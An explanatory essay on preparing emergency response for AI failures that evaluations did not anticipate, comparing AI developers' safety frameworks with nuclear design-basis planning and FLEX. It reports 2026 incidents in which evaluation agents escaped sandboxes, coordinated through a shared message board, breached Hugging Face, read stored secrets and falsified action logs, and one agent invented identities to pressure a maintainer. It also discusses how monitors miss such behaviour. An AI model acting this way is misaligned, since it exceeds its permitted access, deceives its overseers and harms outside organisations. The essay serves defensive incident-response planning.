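# Preparing emergency response for AI failures that no evaluation anticipated

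## What is an AI failure beyond the evaluated threat model?

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, test each new model for dangerous abilities before release. A model's evaluated threat model is the set of dangers, causes and settings that the developer has tested it against and built safeguards for. A failure beyond the evaluated threat model is one that the developer did not test for, or tested for only in a milder form or a different setting. The developer has no safeguard designed for such a failure, so the harm depends largely on how well people respond once it has started.

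Work on emergency response to such failures is recent. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposed a framework for correcting models already in use, with measures up to emergency shutdown, because some catastrophic risks may emerge only after release. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how well the US government could detect and respond to AI emergencies. It drew on counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where experts prepare without knowing exactly what will happen or when.

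### How a developer decides that a model is safe enough

Most large developers publish a safety framework, which sets out which dangers they test for and how they will respond to them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, compares the policies of twelve companies. Most outline thresholds of dangerous capability, and eight set conditions for halting development.

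Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) names four domains of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and a combined domain for automated AI research and misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developer's intentions. Within each domain, Google identifies the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. It then sets a critical capability level, the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along such a path. Staff run "early warning evaluations" to judge how close a model has come, and use an alert threshold to flag models that might reach the level before the next full assessment. If a model reaches the alert threshold, Google makes a response plan, which usually includes security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and deployment safeguards such as further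 training and monitoring. If a model reaches none of the critical capability levels, Google treats the risk as acceptable, because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute much to severe harm.

Other developers use similar lists. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.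 OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards. The method worked in this case because people had already identified the danger, written a test for it and set a threshold.

Reaching no threshold does not show that a model's risk is acceptable, because thresholds cover only the paths to harm that somebody foresaw. Google commits to keep looking for further risk domains, but a general intention to look is weaker than a procedure for doing so. Anthropic concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot yet specify in detail, in advance, which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and most companies scored near zero on commitments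 to identify previously unknown risks. Those scores predate the 2026 revisions and grade only written commitments, so companies may do more than the scores suggest.

### Four ways to fall outside the tests

The clearest case is a failure whose cause nobody listed. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) gives the example of serious psychological harm that emerges in vulnerable people over long use of a frontier model. A company may well deal with this under another policy, but none of Google's critical capability levels would cover it, because it involves no attacker or weapon.

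A developer can also anticipate the right danger but underestimate its size. The tsunami that flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011 was about 14 metres high, but the plant was designed for 5.7 metres, according to Liu (2025), in *Strategies for Nuclear Structures Under DEC, BDBA and Unforeseen Events*. In a hypothetical AI counterpart, a developer's safeguards keep a science graduate from making a known biological weapon, but the developer then faces a well-funded team working on a new one. Anthropic treats these as separate thresholds and recommends a higher standard of protection for the second, so a developer that had prepared only for the graduate would be underprepared for the team.

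Several small failures can combine even when each part of a system passes its own test. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) takes this idea from Charles Perrow, a sociologist of industrial accidents, who argued that small failures interact in unexpected ways when a system is complex and its parts depend closely on one another. In the AI version, a model produces a plausible but wrong output, which passes through review, publication and decision steps that each work as intended, so testing those steps one at a time would reveal nothing to fix.

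A failure can also fall outside the threat model because it happens in a setting that nobody tested. Companies built many of their safeguards for public release, and Google's framework requires safeguards against misuse for external deployment but not for internal use. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its production safeguards and monitors were not running on an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, when its models broke out of the evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Internal use was added to the threat model only after this incident. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company began rewriting its Preparedness Framework the next month. By November it was monitoring all internal uses that involve tools, according to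 EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

### The nuclear terms, and the terms for response

Nuclear engineers have long had names for both sides of this boundary. The design basis is the set of accidents and natural hazards that designers must build a plant to withstand, and that its licence assumes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry *Design-basis accident* adds that the plant must withstand such an accident without losing the systems that protect public health and safety. A beyond-design-basis event is an accident or hazard more severe than, or different from, those in the design basis. The Commission's entry *Beyond design-basis accidents* describes sequences that are possible but that designers did not fully consider because they judged them too unlikely.

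An AI model's evaluated threat model is roughly like a reactor's design basis, which defines the failures that the builder has prepared for. The parallel is loose because nuclear designers often considered an event before leaving it out of the design basis, whereas an AI developer may never have thought of the failure at all.

Response capacity is what an organisation has left when a failure crosses that boundary. It consists of the people, tools, authority and rehearsed procedures that let the organisation limit harm after a failure has begun. With AI, three actions matter most:

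- Rollback replaces a deployed model or system with an earlier version that its operators believe to be safe. The earlier version of a model usually comes from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its weights from some point in training.
- Shutdown stops a model or agent from running, at any level from one session to a whole data centre. (An agent is a model that takes actions through software tools.)
- Containment limits what a system that is still running, or its copies, can reach and affect.

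The meaning of "containment" varies. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) uses it for every step that stops an ongoing incident, including cutting power to data centres, while Stelling and colleagues use it for security controls meant to prevent a model from being stolen or escaping. The narrower sense is more useful for planning because stopping a system and confining it require different tools.

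A trigger is the observation or threshold that requires or allows responders to act. Gruetzemacher, following the 2026 International AI Safety Report, defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems are no longer under anyone's control and regaining control would be very costly or impossible. A failure can be well outside the threat model without being close to a loss of control.

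### Why more testing does not close the gap

Testing for more threats helps, but each evaluation needs a hypothesis about what could go wrong. Google designs its early warning evaluations to test the specific scenarios that its threat modelling has identified, so another round of them mostly yields better knowledge of dangers already imagined. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) points out that models may also act differently under test than in use, in which case passing is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Testing also carries some risk of its own, as in the Hugging Face incident, which began during an evaluation.

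The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen. That chance is about N₁/N, where N is the number of observations so far and N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

If a record of 200 AI incidents contained 30 that were each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next incident would be of a new kind would be about 30/200, or 15%. This estimate comes from comparing each incident with the other 199. For 30 of the 200, the others include nothing like it, so 15% of the incidents would have surprised someone who knew only the rest. Over the next ten incidents, the chance that at least one is of a new kind is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%.

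The chance that the next incident is of a new kind falls slowly as the record grows. If the record grew to 400 incidents, with 40 of them the only one of their kind, the chance would still be 10%. Test findings can also enlarge the record, with less harm to the public, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

All of this assumes that each incident is an independent draw from one fixed mix of kinds. Changing capabilities break that assumption. A new model that can string together security exploits unaided can fail in ways its predecessor could not, so the old record would not include those failures. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* cites "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as a reason why safety cases, structured arguments from evidence about a system's risk, are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Developers also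 repair the faults they know about, which makes new kinds a larger share of later failures. Both effects suggest that 15% would be too low for the next generation of models, but nobody could tell from the old record by how much.

The figure also depends on how finely the person keeping the record sorts incidents into kinds. It shows only whether a kind of incident is new, and a new kind may be trivial.

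Nuclear engineers face a similar problem. Liu reports that they class an accident as design-basis if they expect it to happen at a given reactor between once in 100 years and once in 100,000 years. For unforeseen events, they have no lower bound on frequency to design against, and Liu concludes that such failures may be unavoidable even in a plant built to code.

### Prevention or response

A sceptic can accept that surprises will come and still hold that a dollar spent on evaluation and prevention averts more harm than one spent on standby teams. This argument is strongest for the worst cases. Gruetzemacher, who argues for response planning, accepts that a response plan is useless where regaining control is impossible, and Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Mengesha says that prevention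 still dominates expected-value calculations for existential risk. Standby capacity also uses money and computing power that could go to testing. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring alone carries a compute overhead of about 20%.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank work on AI security. Incident-response frameworks and playbooks ranked third for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. This is roughly what one would expect of cheap, neglected work, though the ranking records judgements rather than measured results.

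The usual argument is that prevention and response fail in different ways. Prevention fails when evaluators did not list the danger or their test misses it, while response fails when people notice too late, lack the tools or authority to act, or can no longer reach the system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that frontier AI will cause some incidents even with safeguards, and Mengesha argues that this changes where additional effort does the most good.

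Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 situations could each become a serious failure and that prevention stops 99% of them, leaving ten. If better evaluation would prevent half of these, and a response team would stop half of them in time, the cheaper option is better. But suppose that eight of the ten came from causes nobody had listed. Better tests for the listed dangers could then remove at most two, while the response team could still work on all ten. The case for response therefore depends on how much of the remaining risk is unlisted, and the Good–Turing argument gives some reason to think that the share is not small.

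The reply also depends on evaluation and detection being separate, but they are less separate than it implies. According to Somani and colleagues, current detection methods rely on evaluations before release and on monitoring by the developers themselves. A model that behaves well whenever it appears to be watched could pass the evaluations and also escape the monitoring.

Response plans can also overlook failures that no one anticipated. Wasil and colleagues recommend formal plans for specific risk scenarios, and Mengesha proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments would file if-then plans for a library of scenarios. Both ideas would probably improve coordination, but both start from a list of anticipated scenarios. Function-based response starts from what responders must keep working or must stop, whatever the cause. The US nuclear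 industry took this approach after Fukushima with FLEX, its system of portable equipment, standard connections and shared depots. Similarly, an engineer who can cut an AI agent's network access does not need to know first whether a thief, a bad instruction or a flaw in training caused the agent's behavior.

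## What happened when AI agents did something no test had planned for?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. In this benchmark, each agent has to turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol. Two METR staff members wrote the report with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

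OpenAI's evaluated threat model did not cover cooperation between agents in separate runs. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI names only three risks behind its network controls: unauthorised outbound traffic, prohibited destinations, and too little visibility into what a model did on the network. ExploitGym measured whether a model could exploit a flaw, and nobody had written a test for what many agents would do when they were stuck. Agents were often stuck. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

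### The signals and the decisions

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach. It left a note requesting the file on an internal service that supplied software packages to agents. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own, and they gradually came to use the service as a message board. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet without permission. Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the internet access, but the leaders who handled the next stage of the incident in July did not know how much the messages mattered.

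On 27 June, a security monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network entry points to see which are open. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Responders did not discover until July that agents had gained administrator access to the service on 26 June.

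Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the service and it went down. Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found the administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline that day, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service with the known flaw blocked, and told the software's maker about the flaw. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July (all times are UTC), agents were on the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

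Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. It did not yet know that the intruders were its own agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

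At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged an unusual pattern of requests from accounts linked to the package service. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion into its systems. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That was true of the 19 July alert, but later activity against OpenAI's own infrastructure, which was not part of the attack on Hugging Face, had triggered it. OpenAI's monitoring never detected the attack. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after the attack, the company would probably have learned of its role from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found an OpenAI hostname in their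 evidence.

OpenAI began containment on 20 July by cutting off outbound network access for the research workloads and blocking ExploitGym from running. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down every workload that used the research model's family, the first step in withdrawing it. On 29 July, they found one more checkpoint from that family still handling a little traffic and shut it down too.

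### Where the time went

The length of a response is the sum of five parts:

response time = detection + triage + decision + action + verification

Detection lasts from the start of the failure until a person notices it or a tool flags it. Triage is finding out what the signal means. Decision is choosing what to do, and action is the time it takes to do it. Verification is checking that the action worked and that nothing is still running.

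| From | To | Delay | Main part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff notice messages and internet access, late May | Containment begins, 20 July | about 8 weeks | decision |
| Port-sweep alert, 27 June | Containment begins, 20 July | 23 days | decision |
| First compromise of Hugging Face, 11 July | Alert, 19 July | 8 days | detection |
| Alert, 19 July, 12:03 | Staff begin stopping runs, 17:37 | 5 h 34 min | triage and decision |
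| Staff begin stopping runs, 19 July | Staff report model family shut down, 23 July | about 4 days | action |
| Reported shutdown, 23 July | Last known checkpoint shut down, 29 July | 6 days | verification |

The response took about 18 days from the first compromise of Hugging Face, and detection was the longest part at 8 days. Triage and decision on 19 July took only about 1% of the total time. Those hours still mattered, because between the alert and the first stopped run, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster.

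The largest part of the delay after 27 June came from the decision about whether to stop. The alert had come, and responders had correctly identified both the run and the message board. Better sensors would not have helped much, because the people who could recommend a stop already had the main facts and judged a stop unnecessary.

The response on 5 July was fast but weak on verification. Staff fixed the flaw that agents had used and then restarted the evaluations. Any checks they made in between did not reveal that agents could still find another way out.

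Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. That is fair, but stopping the run on 27 June would not necessarily have prevented the breach. OpenAI interrupted its cyber evaluations in early July, and the attack still happened. The research model had also been in training during the weeks when the message board and the internet were accessible, so it may have learned to look for them, and stopping one evaluation would not have undone that. A stop in June would have helped if it had lasted long enough for someone to ask why the agents were talking to each other at all. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", which is a weaker claim than The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

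### Why the signals fitted no category

OpenAI's explanation is that agents can behave in new ways that do not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. OpenAI does not say how each team classified what it saw, but the teams' actions indicate this fairly clearly.

A port sweep normally suggests an intruder, but the traffic on 27 June came from OpenAI's own test of hacking skill, which can be expected to produce traffic that looks like hacking. Once responders had traced the traffic to the test, they probably considered the alert explained. On 5 July they found a security flaw, so they repaired the software and replaced the credentials. This was the normal response to a compromised service, but it did not change the agents' behaviour. The messages that staff saw in May may have looked like one more way for a model to cheat on a task, which is a common problem in training.

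Each of these interpretations was reasonable given what the people involved could see, but none covered a model that acts like an intruder while trying to finish its assigned work. One team had seen the messages in May and the on-call staff had seen them in June, but the leaders of the July response did not have all the information.

### OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI has since changed how it raises and handles alerts. Automated monitors now check the models' written reasoning and actions during training and evaluation, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying. The most severe alerts, such as a likely violation of a critical security boundary, page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

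The important change is that a run now pauses by default unless somebody shows that it can safely continue. In June, the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The new default suits failures that no one anticipated, because the people on call often cannot say what kind of incident they are looking at, and under the old default runs continued while they were unsure. If the 30-minute rule had applied to the alert of 12:03 on 19 July, staff would have paused the runs by 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

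The rule depends on what counts as a false positive. The alert of 27 June correctly identified a port sweep, and responders knew which test had caused it. A tired engineer could dismiss such an alert because "it is only the hacking evaluation". To prevent that, responders would have to show that the run was allowed to do what it did, which is harder than showing which test the activity came from.

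OpenAI is also writing severity-based triggers, which will specify the behaviours that staff must escalate and the response to each. Its examples are attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and bypassing another company's security controls. These examples closely follow the July incident, though a trigger based on crossing a boundary should catch other kinds of incident too. The company says it will also decide who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. In August, the triggers and these decision rights were still in development, as were tools to stop whole classes of evaluation at once.

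### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That timing is plausible because the second message board was running about two and a half days before the first breach, and METR found that more than 50 agents had joined the main board within a few hours of its first message. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning would also have found plenty of evidence. One agent reasoned, "There is a shared message board", and many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task before they joined in.

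The claim is still weaker evidence than it sounds. OpenAI studied the incident, improved its monitors' ability to catch this kind of behaviour, and then assessed them on the same incident, so the result doesn't show how well they would catch a new one. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate. Even if the monitors do page someone, a page is only an alert, which was not enough in June.

METR and Redwood Research did not check the claim. Their three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and almost all the transcripts they read dated from 7 to 13 July, so their evidence did not cover the decisions made in May, in June and on 19 July. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded from review the effectiveness of its safeguards, its investigation and its planned remedies. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where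 its report notes otherwise.

The investigators found that agents had falsified the recorded output of some of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts METR received. All the cases they noticed were small tests, but they warn that they could have missed subtler ones. OpenAI writes that no attempt of this kind that it observed affected the logs its monitors see. Both statements can be true if the monitors read a different record from those transcripts. If they read the same record, a monitor that relies on logged actions may at some point read output that an agent has falsified.

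### What Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute found

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with the company running the test environment.

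The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so detection took roughly three months. Once Anthropic began its review on 23 July, it stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, identified all three incidents by the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything. Another company's bad news prompted the review, rather than an alert, and without that news the incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer.

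In its *Incident Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, said that agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber evaluation. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

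The behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The evaluation team started reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. After recognising a problem, AISI and Anthropic stopped their tests within a day, and OpenAI began stopping its own within six hours. But detection had taken up to three days at AISI, eight days at OpenAI and about three months at Anthropic.

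### Detecting a failure that nobody has defined

The alerts in these incidents all came from ordinary security and reliability monitoring, not from tools built to catch misbehaving agents. They were triggered by a port sweep, an overloaded service, odd account activity and an unusual data transfer. Because this monitoring detects departures from normal operation, it caught failures that nobody had described in advance. However, it missed the attack on Hugging Face and all three of Anthropic's incidents, and when it did raise an alert, it gave people little idea of what the alert meant.

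Developers can do better by monitoring technical boundaries. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that looks for a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it or unexpectedly obtaining internet access. When the classifier flags such an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is function-based response on a small scale. The first response needs no triage or decision, since people work out the cause after the task has ended. But some failures, such as Mengesha's example of psychological harm, cross no technical boundary, so this kind of classifier would miss them.

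The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* instead sets warning levels from 0 to 5, based on how worrying the accumulated evidence is. It borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. Its seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour.

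| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation with no indicators |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Multiple incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
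| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised and corrections ineffective, with harm at scale |

The Hugging Face incident is hard to place on this scale. The agents were in a controlled evaluation, which suggests Level 1. But they took credentials, coordinated outside human control, tried to falsify records and compromised a real company's systems, which is close to the description of Level 4. The lower levels are based on the assumption that the effects of activity in a research environment stay there, but in July they spread beyond it. For agents with network access, the level should probably depend much more on what they did and could reach than on whether the run was officially a test.

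The scale is more useful to policymakers who want to follow a trend than to an engineer on call. On 27 June it would have given a rating of Level 1 but no instruction. A trigger has to connect an observation to an action and to a person who is allowed to take it. OpenAI's plans for training runs come closer because they tie the severity of misbehaviour to one of three responses: immediate containment, a fix during the run, or a fix before the next run.

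### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 agents a day and one of them does something seriously wrong. A monitor catches that agent, but also wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. Staff then receive about 51 alerts, of which one is real. If each alert takes half an hour to check, checking them all takes about 25 hours of work a day.

Pausing on every alert can still make sense. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, C the harm from a needless pause, and L the harm that a pause would prevent if the alert is real. Pausing is better when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/(C + L). If L is 200 times C, the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%, and an alert with a 2% chance of being real is well above it. If L is only 20 times C, the threshold is 1/21, or nearly 5%, and staff should check the same alert before pausing. The choice therefore depends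 a lot on how narrow the pause can be, because stopping one agent disrupts far less work than stopping a whole evaluation.

The summer's events suggest that L is large, even counting only the developer's own losses. OpenAI reports in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that, partly because of the incident, it paused reinforcement learning, a main stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Two weeks is as long as 672 half-hour pauses, and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August.

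The calculation leaves out how false alarms affect the people who handle them. Someone who clears 50 false alerts for each real one will start to expect the next alert to be false. Anthropic has seen something similar in training. Its automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, but in some cases human reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in use for longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

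OpenAI's monitoring works in stages, partly to keep this burden down. Detectors that use little compute check everything a model produces and pass possible problems to slower, more capable automated investigators. In the example above, if a second stage removed nine in ten of the false alerts and kept the real one, about six alerts a day would remain. Staff could check those in three hours.

Automated investigators have weaknesses too. On the forum LessWrong, readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* discussed what happens when one employee handles alerts from hundreds or thousands of agents and sees only summaries written by other models. One reader feared that those models might describe a misbehaving agent too favourably. There is some evidence for this, since a model that METR used to analyse transcripts failed to spell out that one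 agent's malicious act was deceptive. Another reader replied that an alert about an agent hacking Hugging Face should be easy to recognise. That seems right for July 2026, when a single transcript often showed the whole incident. It would be less true if future agents divided the work so that no single transcript looked alarming. Staff would then need monitoring that compares activity across runs.

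## How did nuclear regulators prepare for accidents outside the design basis?

OpenAI's responders had an accurate alert in June 2026 and settled on an explanation that made it seem harmless. Operators at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, made a similar mistake on 28 March 1979. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, the reactor shut down, and a relief valve opened to let out excess pressure and then stuck open. A light on the control panel had gone out, which showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators thought the valve was closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Another instrument seemed to show too much water in the system, so the operators cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water, and about half of the core melted.

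### Procedures that need no diagnosis

Before the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear plants had a separate emergency procedure for each kind of accident, such as a broken pipe or a failed pump. Operators had to identify the accident before they could choose a procedure, and if they guessed wrong, they followed the wrong one. After Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made plants rewrite these procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms, such as a rising temperature, without first finding the cause.

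In the version for reactors built by Westinghouse, staff repeatedly check six safety functions in order of priority. They check that the chain reaction has stopped, then that the core is cool, then that its heat can be removed. They then check the strength of the reactor vessel, the containment (the sealed, reinforced structure that keeps radioactive material in if the fuel melts) and the amount of coolant. Each check is a short series of yes-or-no questions about instrument readings. If sensors above the core read more than 1,200°F (about 650°C), operators go straight to the instructions for an overheating core, whatever the cause. With procedures like these, the operators at Three Mile Island could have restored the cooling water without knowing that the valve was stuck.

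Symptom-based procedures still depend on working instruments and pumps. Two later rules dealt with the loss of equipment. The first, from 1988, covered station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power from both the grid and the emergency generators. Each plant had to show it could survive a blackout for a set time, usually four or eight hours. Some plants relied on batteries and on cooling systems that need no alternating current, while others had an extra diesel generator or gas turbine, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Diverse and Flexible Coping Strategies (FLEX) Implementation Guide* (2016), the industry association's manual for plant operators. The rule protected a plant only if someone restored power within the set time.

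The second followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. In February 2002, the NRC ordered plants to prepare for large fires and explosions. The strategies had to protect the same three functions that FLEX later would: core cooling, containment, and cooling of the spent fuel pools. However, the NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard to Requirements for Mitigation Strategies* (2012) explains that the planners had in mind a local event that would damage part of a single reactor unit.

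### Why the backups at Fukushima failed together

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid. Three of its six reactors were running, and they shut down automatically. Emergency diesel generators started at all six units, and the NRC considers the plant's response up to that point normal. About 40 minutes later, the first large tsunami wave flooded the site. Units 1 to 5 lost all alternating-current power. Units 1 and 2 also lost direct current early, which disabled most of their instruments. The other units lost direct current later. Operators could no longer cool the fuel in Unit 1 after several hours, in Unit 3 after about 36 hours and in Unit 2 after about 70 hours. The fuel in each was damaged soon afterwards.

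The plant had 13 emergency generators, but most were low down in buildings near the sea, where one flood could reach them all. Two air-cooled generators for Units 2 and 4 were in a different building and survived, but the water ruined the switchgear that connected them to the reactors. Only an air-cooled generator at Unit 6 kept supplying power, and operators later shared its output with Unit 5.

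A little arithmetic shows why more generators of the same kind would not have helped. Suppose that each generator has a chance p of failing on its own when needed, and that there is a chance c of some shared cause disabling all of them. With n generators, the chance that every one fails is

c + (1 − c)pⁿ

If p is 2% and c is 0.1%, two generators both fail about 0.14% of the time. A third in the same room lowers the figure to about 0.10%, and adding more cannot bring it below that, because the shared cause can still disable them all. If the plant instead adds a portable generator that fails one time in ten but is stored where the shared cause cannot reach it, the chance of losing all power falls to 0.014%, far lower than with the third generator, even though the portable one is less reliable.

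Workers at Fukushima improvised with portable equipment. They took batteries out of cars to power instruments and used fire engines to pump water into the reactors. They laid a cable from a power-supply truck to Unit 2, but a hydrogen explosion at Unit 1 damaged the cable almost as soon as it was ready. The crews knew which functions they had to restore, but they had to find equipment, work out how to connect it and clear a way through debris while the fuel was heating up.

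### The order of March 2012

A year after the tsunami, the NRC issued order EA-12-049 to the operators of every US power reactor. The agency judged a similar accident unlikely in the United States and saw no imminent danger in letting the plants run, but it required each site to prepare for losing all alternating-current power and normal access to the ultimate heat sink at the same time. The ultimate heat sink is the sea, river or other body of water that absorbs the plant's heat. Operators must be able to maintain or restore core cooling, containment and spent fuel cooling indefinitely, at all the reactors on the site at once and in every mode of operation, including refuelling.

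The NRC's *Mitigating Strategies* (2015) explains that the order aimed to make plants more flexible "instead of figuring out which events might happen". It took this approach because many causes lead to a few effects. An earthquake, a flood and an ice storm damage a plant in different ways, but each can cut off its power and cooling water, and uncooled fuel will overheat whatever the cause. The Nuclear Energy Institute calls the range of events beyond the design basis "essentially unlimited". Planners could list all the functions that keep fuel from melting, but not all of those events. The industry's guide therefore names no initiating event, and a plant plans its response starting from a loss of power.

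Dropping the time limit mattered almost as much. The NRC's task force had recommended that plants be able to survive for at least 8 hours with installed equipment and up to 72 hours with further equipment and planning. Any fixed limit assumes that help will arrive in time, and Fukushima had just shown how wrong that assumption can be. The order instead requires each plant to show how it will keep going until outside supplies can sustain it.

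The NRC also largely let plant operators decide how to meet its requirements. When it made the order a permanent rule, the NRC (2019) declined to make staffing and communications separate requirements, because an operator might devise a strategy that needed less of either.

Each plant still considers particular hazards, but later in its planning, when it decides where to keep equipment and how to move it. These hazards are earthquakes, floods, high winds, extreme cold and extreme heat. Staff usually have enough warning of a hurricane to put pumps in place beforehand, but they may have almost none before a tornado, which may also block the roads.

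### How FLEX works

The order divides the response into three phases. In the first, operators use installed equipment that still works, such as batteries and pumps driven by the reactor's own steam. In the second, they bring out portable generators, pumps and hoses kept at or near the site. In the third, equipment and supplies arrive from elsewhere to keep the functions going for as long as necessary. Each plant calculates how long its phases last, mostly to make sure that the next source of power or water is running before the previous one runs out.

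Under a rule known as N+1, sites keep one more set of portable equipment than they have reactors, so a site with two reactors would normally have three portable pumps and three sets of power supplies. But a site with one pump big enough for both reactors needs only a second pump of the same size, and a site with two separate methods for the same job needs no spare for either. For hoses and cables, a plant can keep 10% extra, as long as the spares include the longest single piece. A plant that needs 5,000 feet of hose in 50-foot lengths can therefore keep ten extra lengths.

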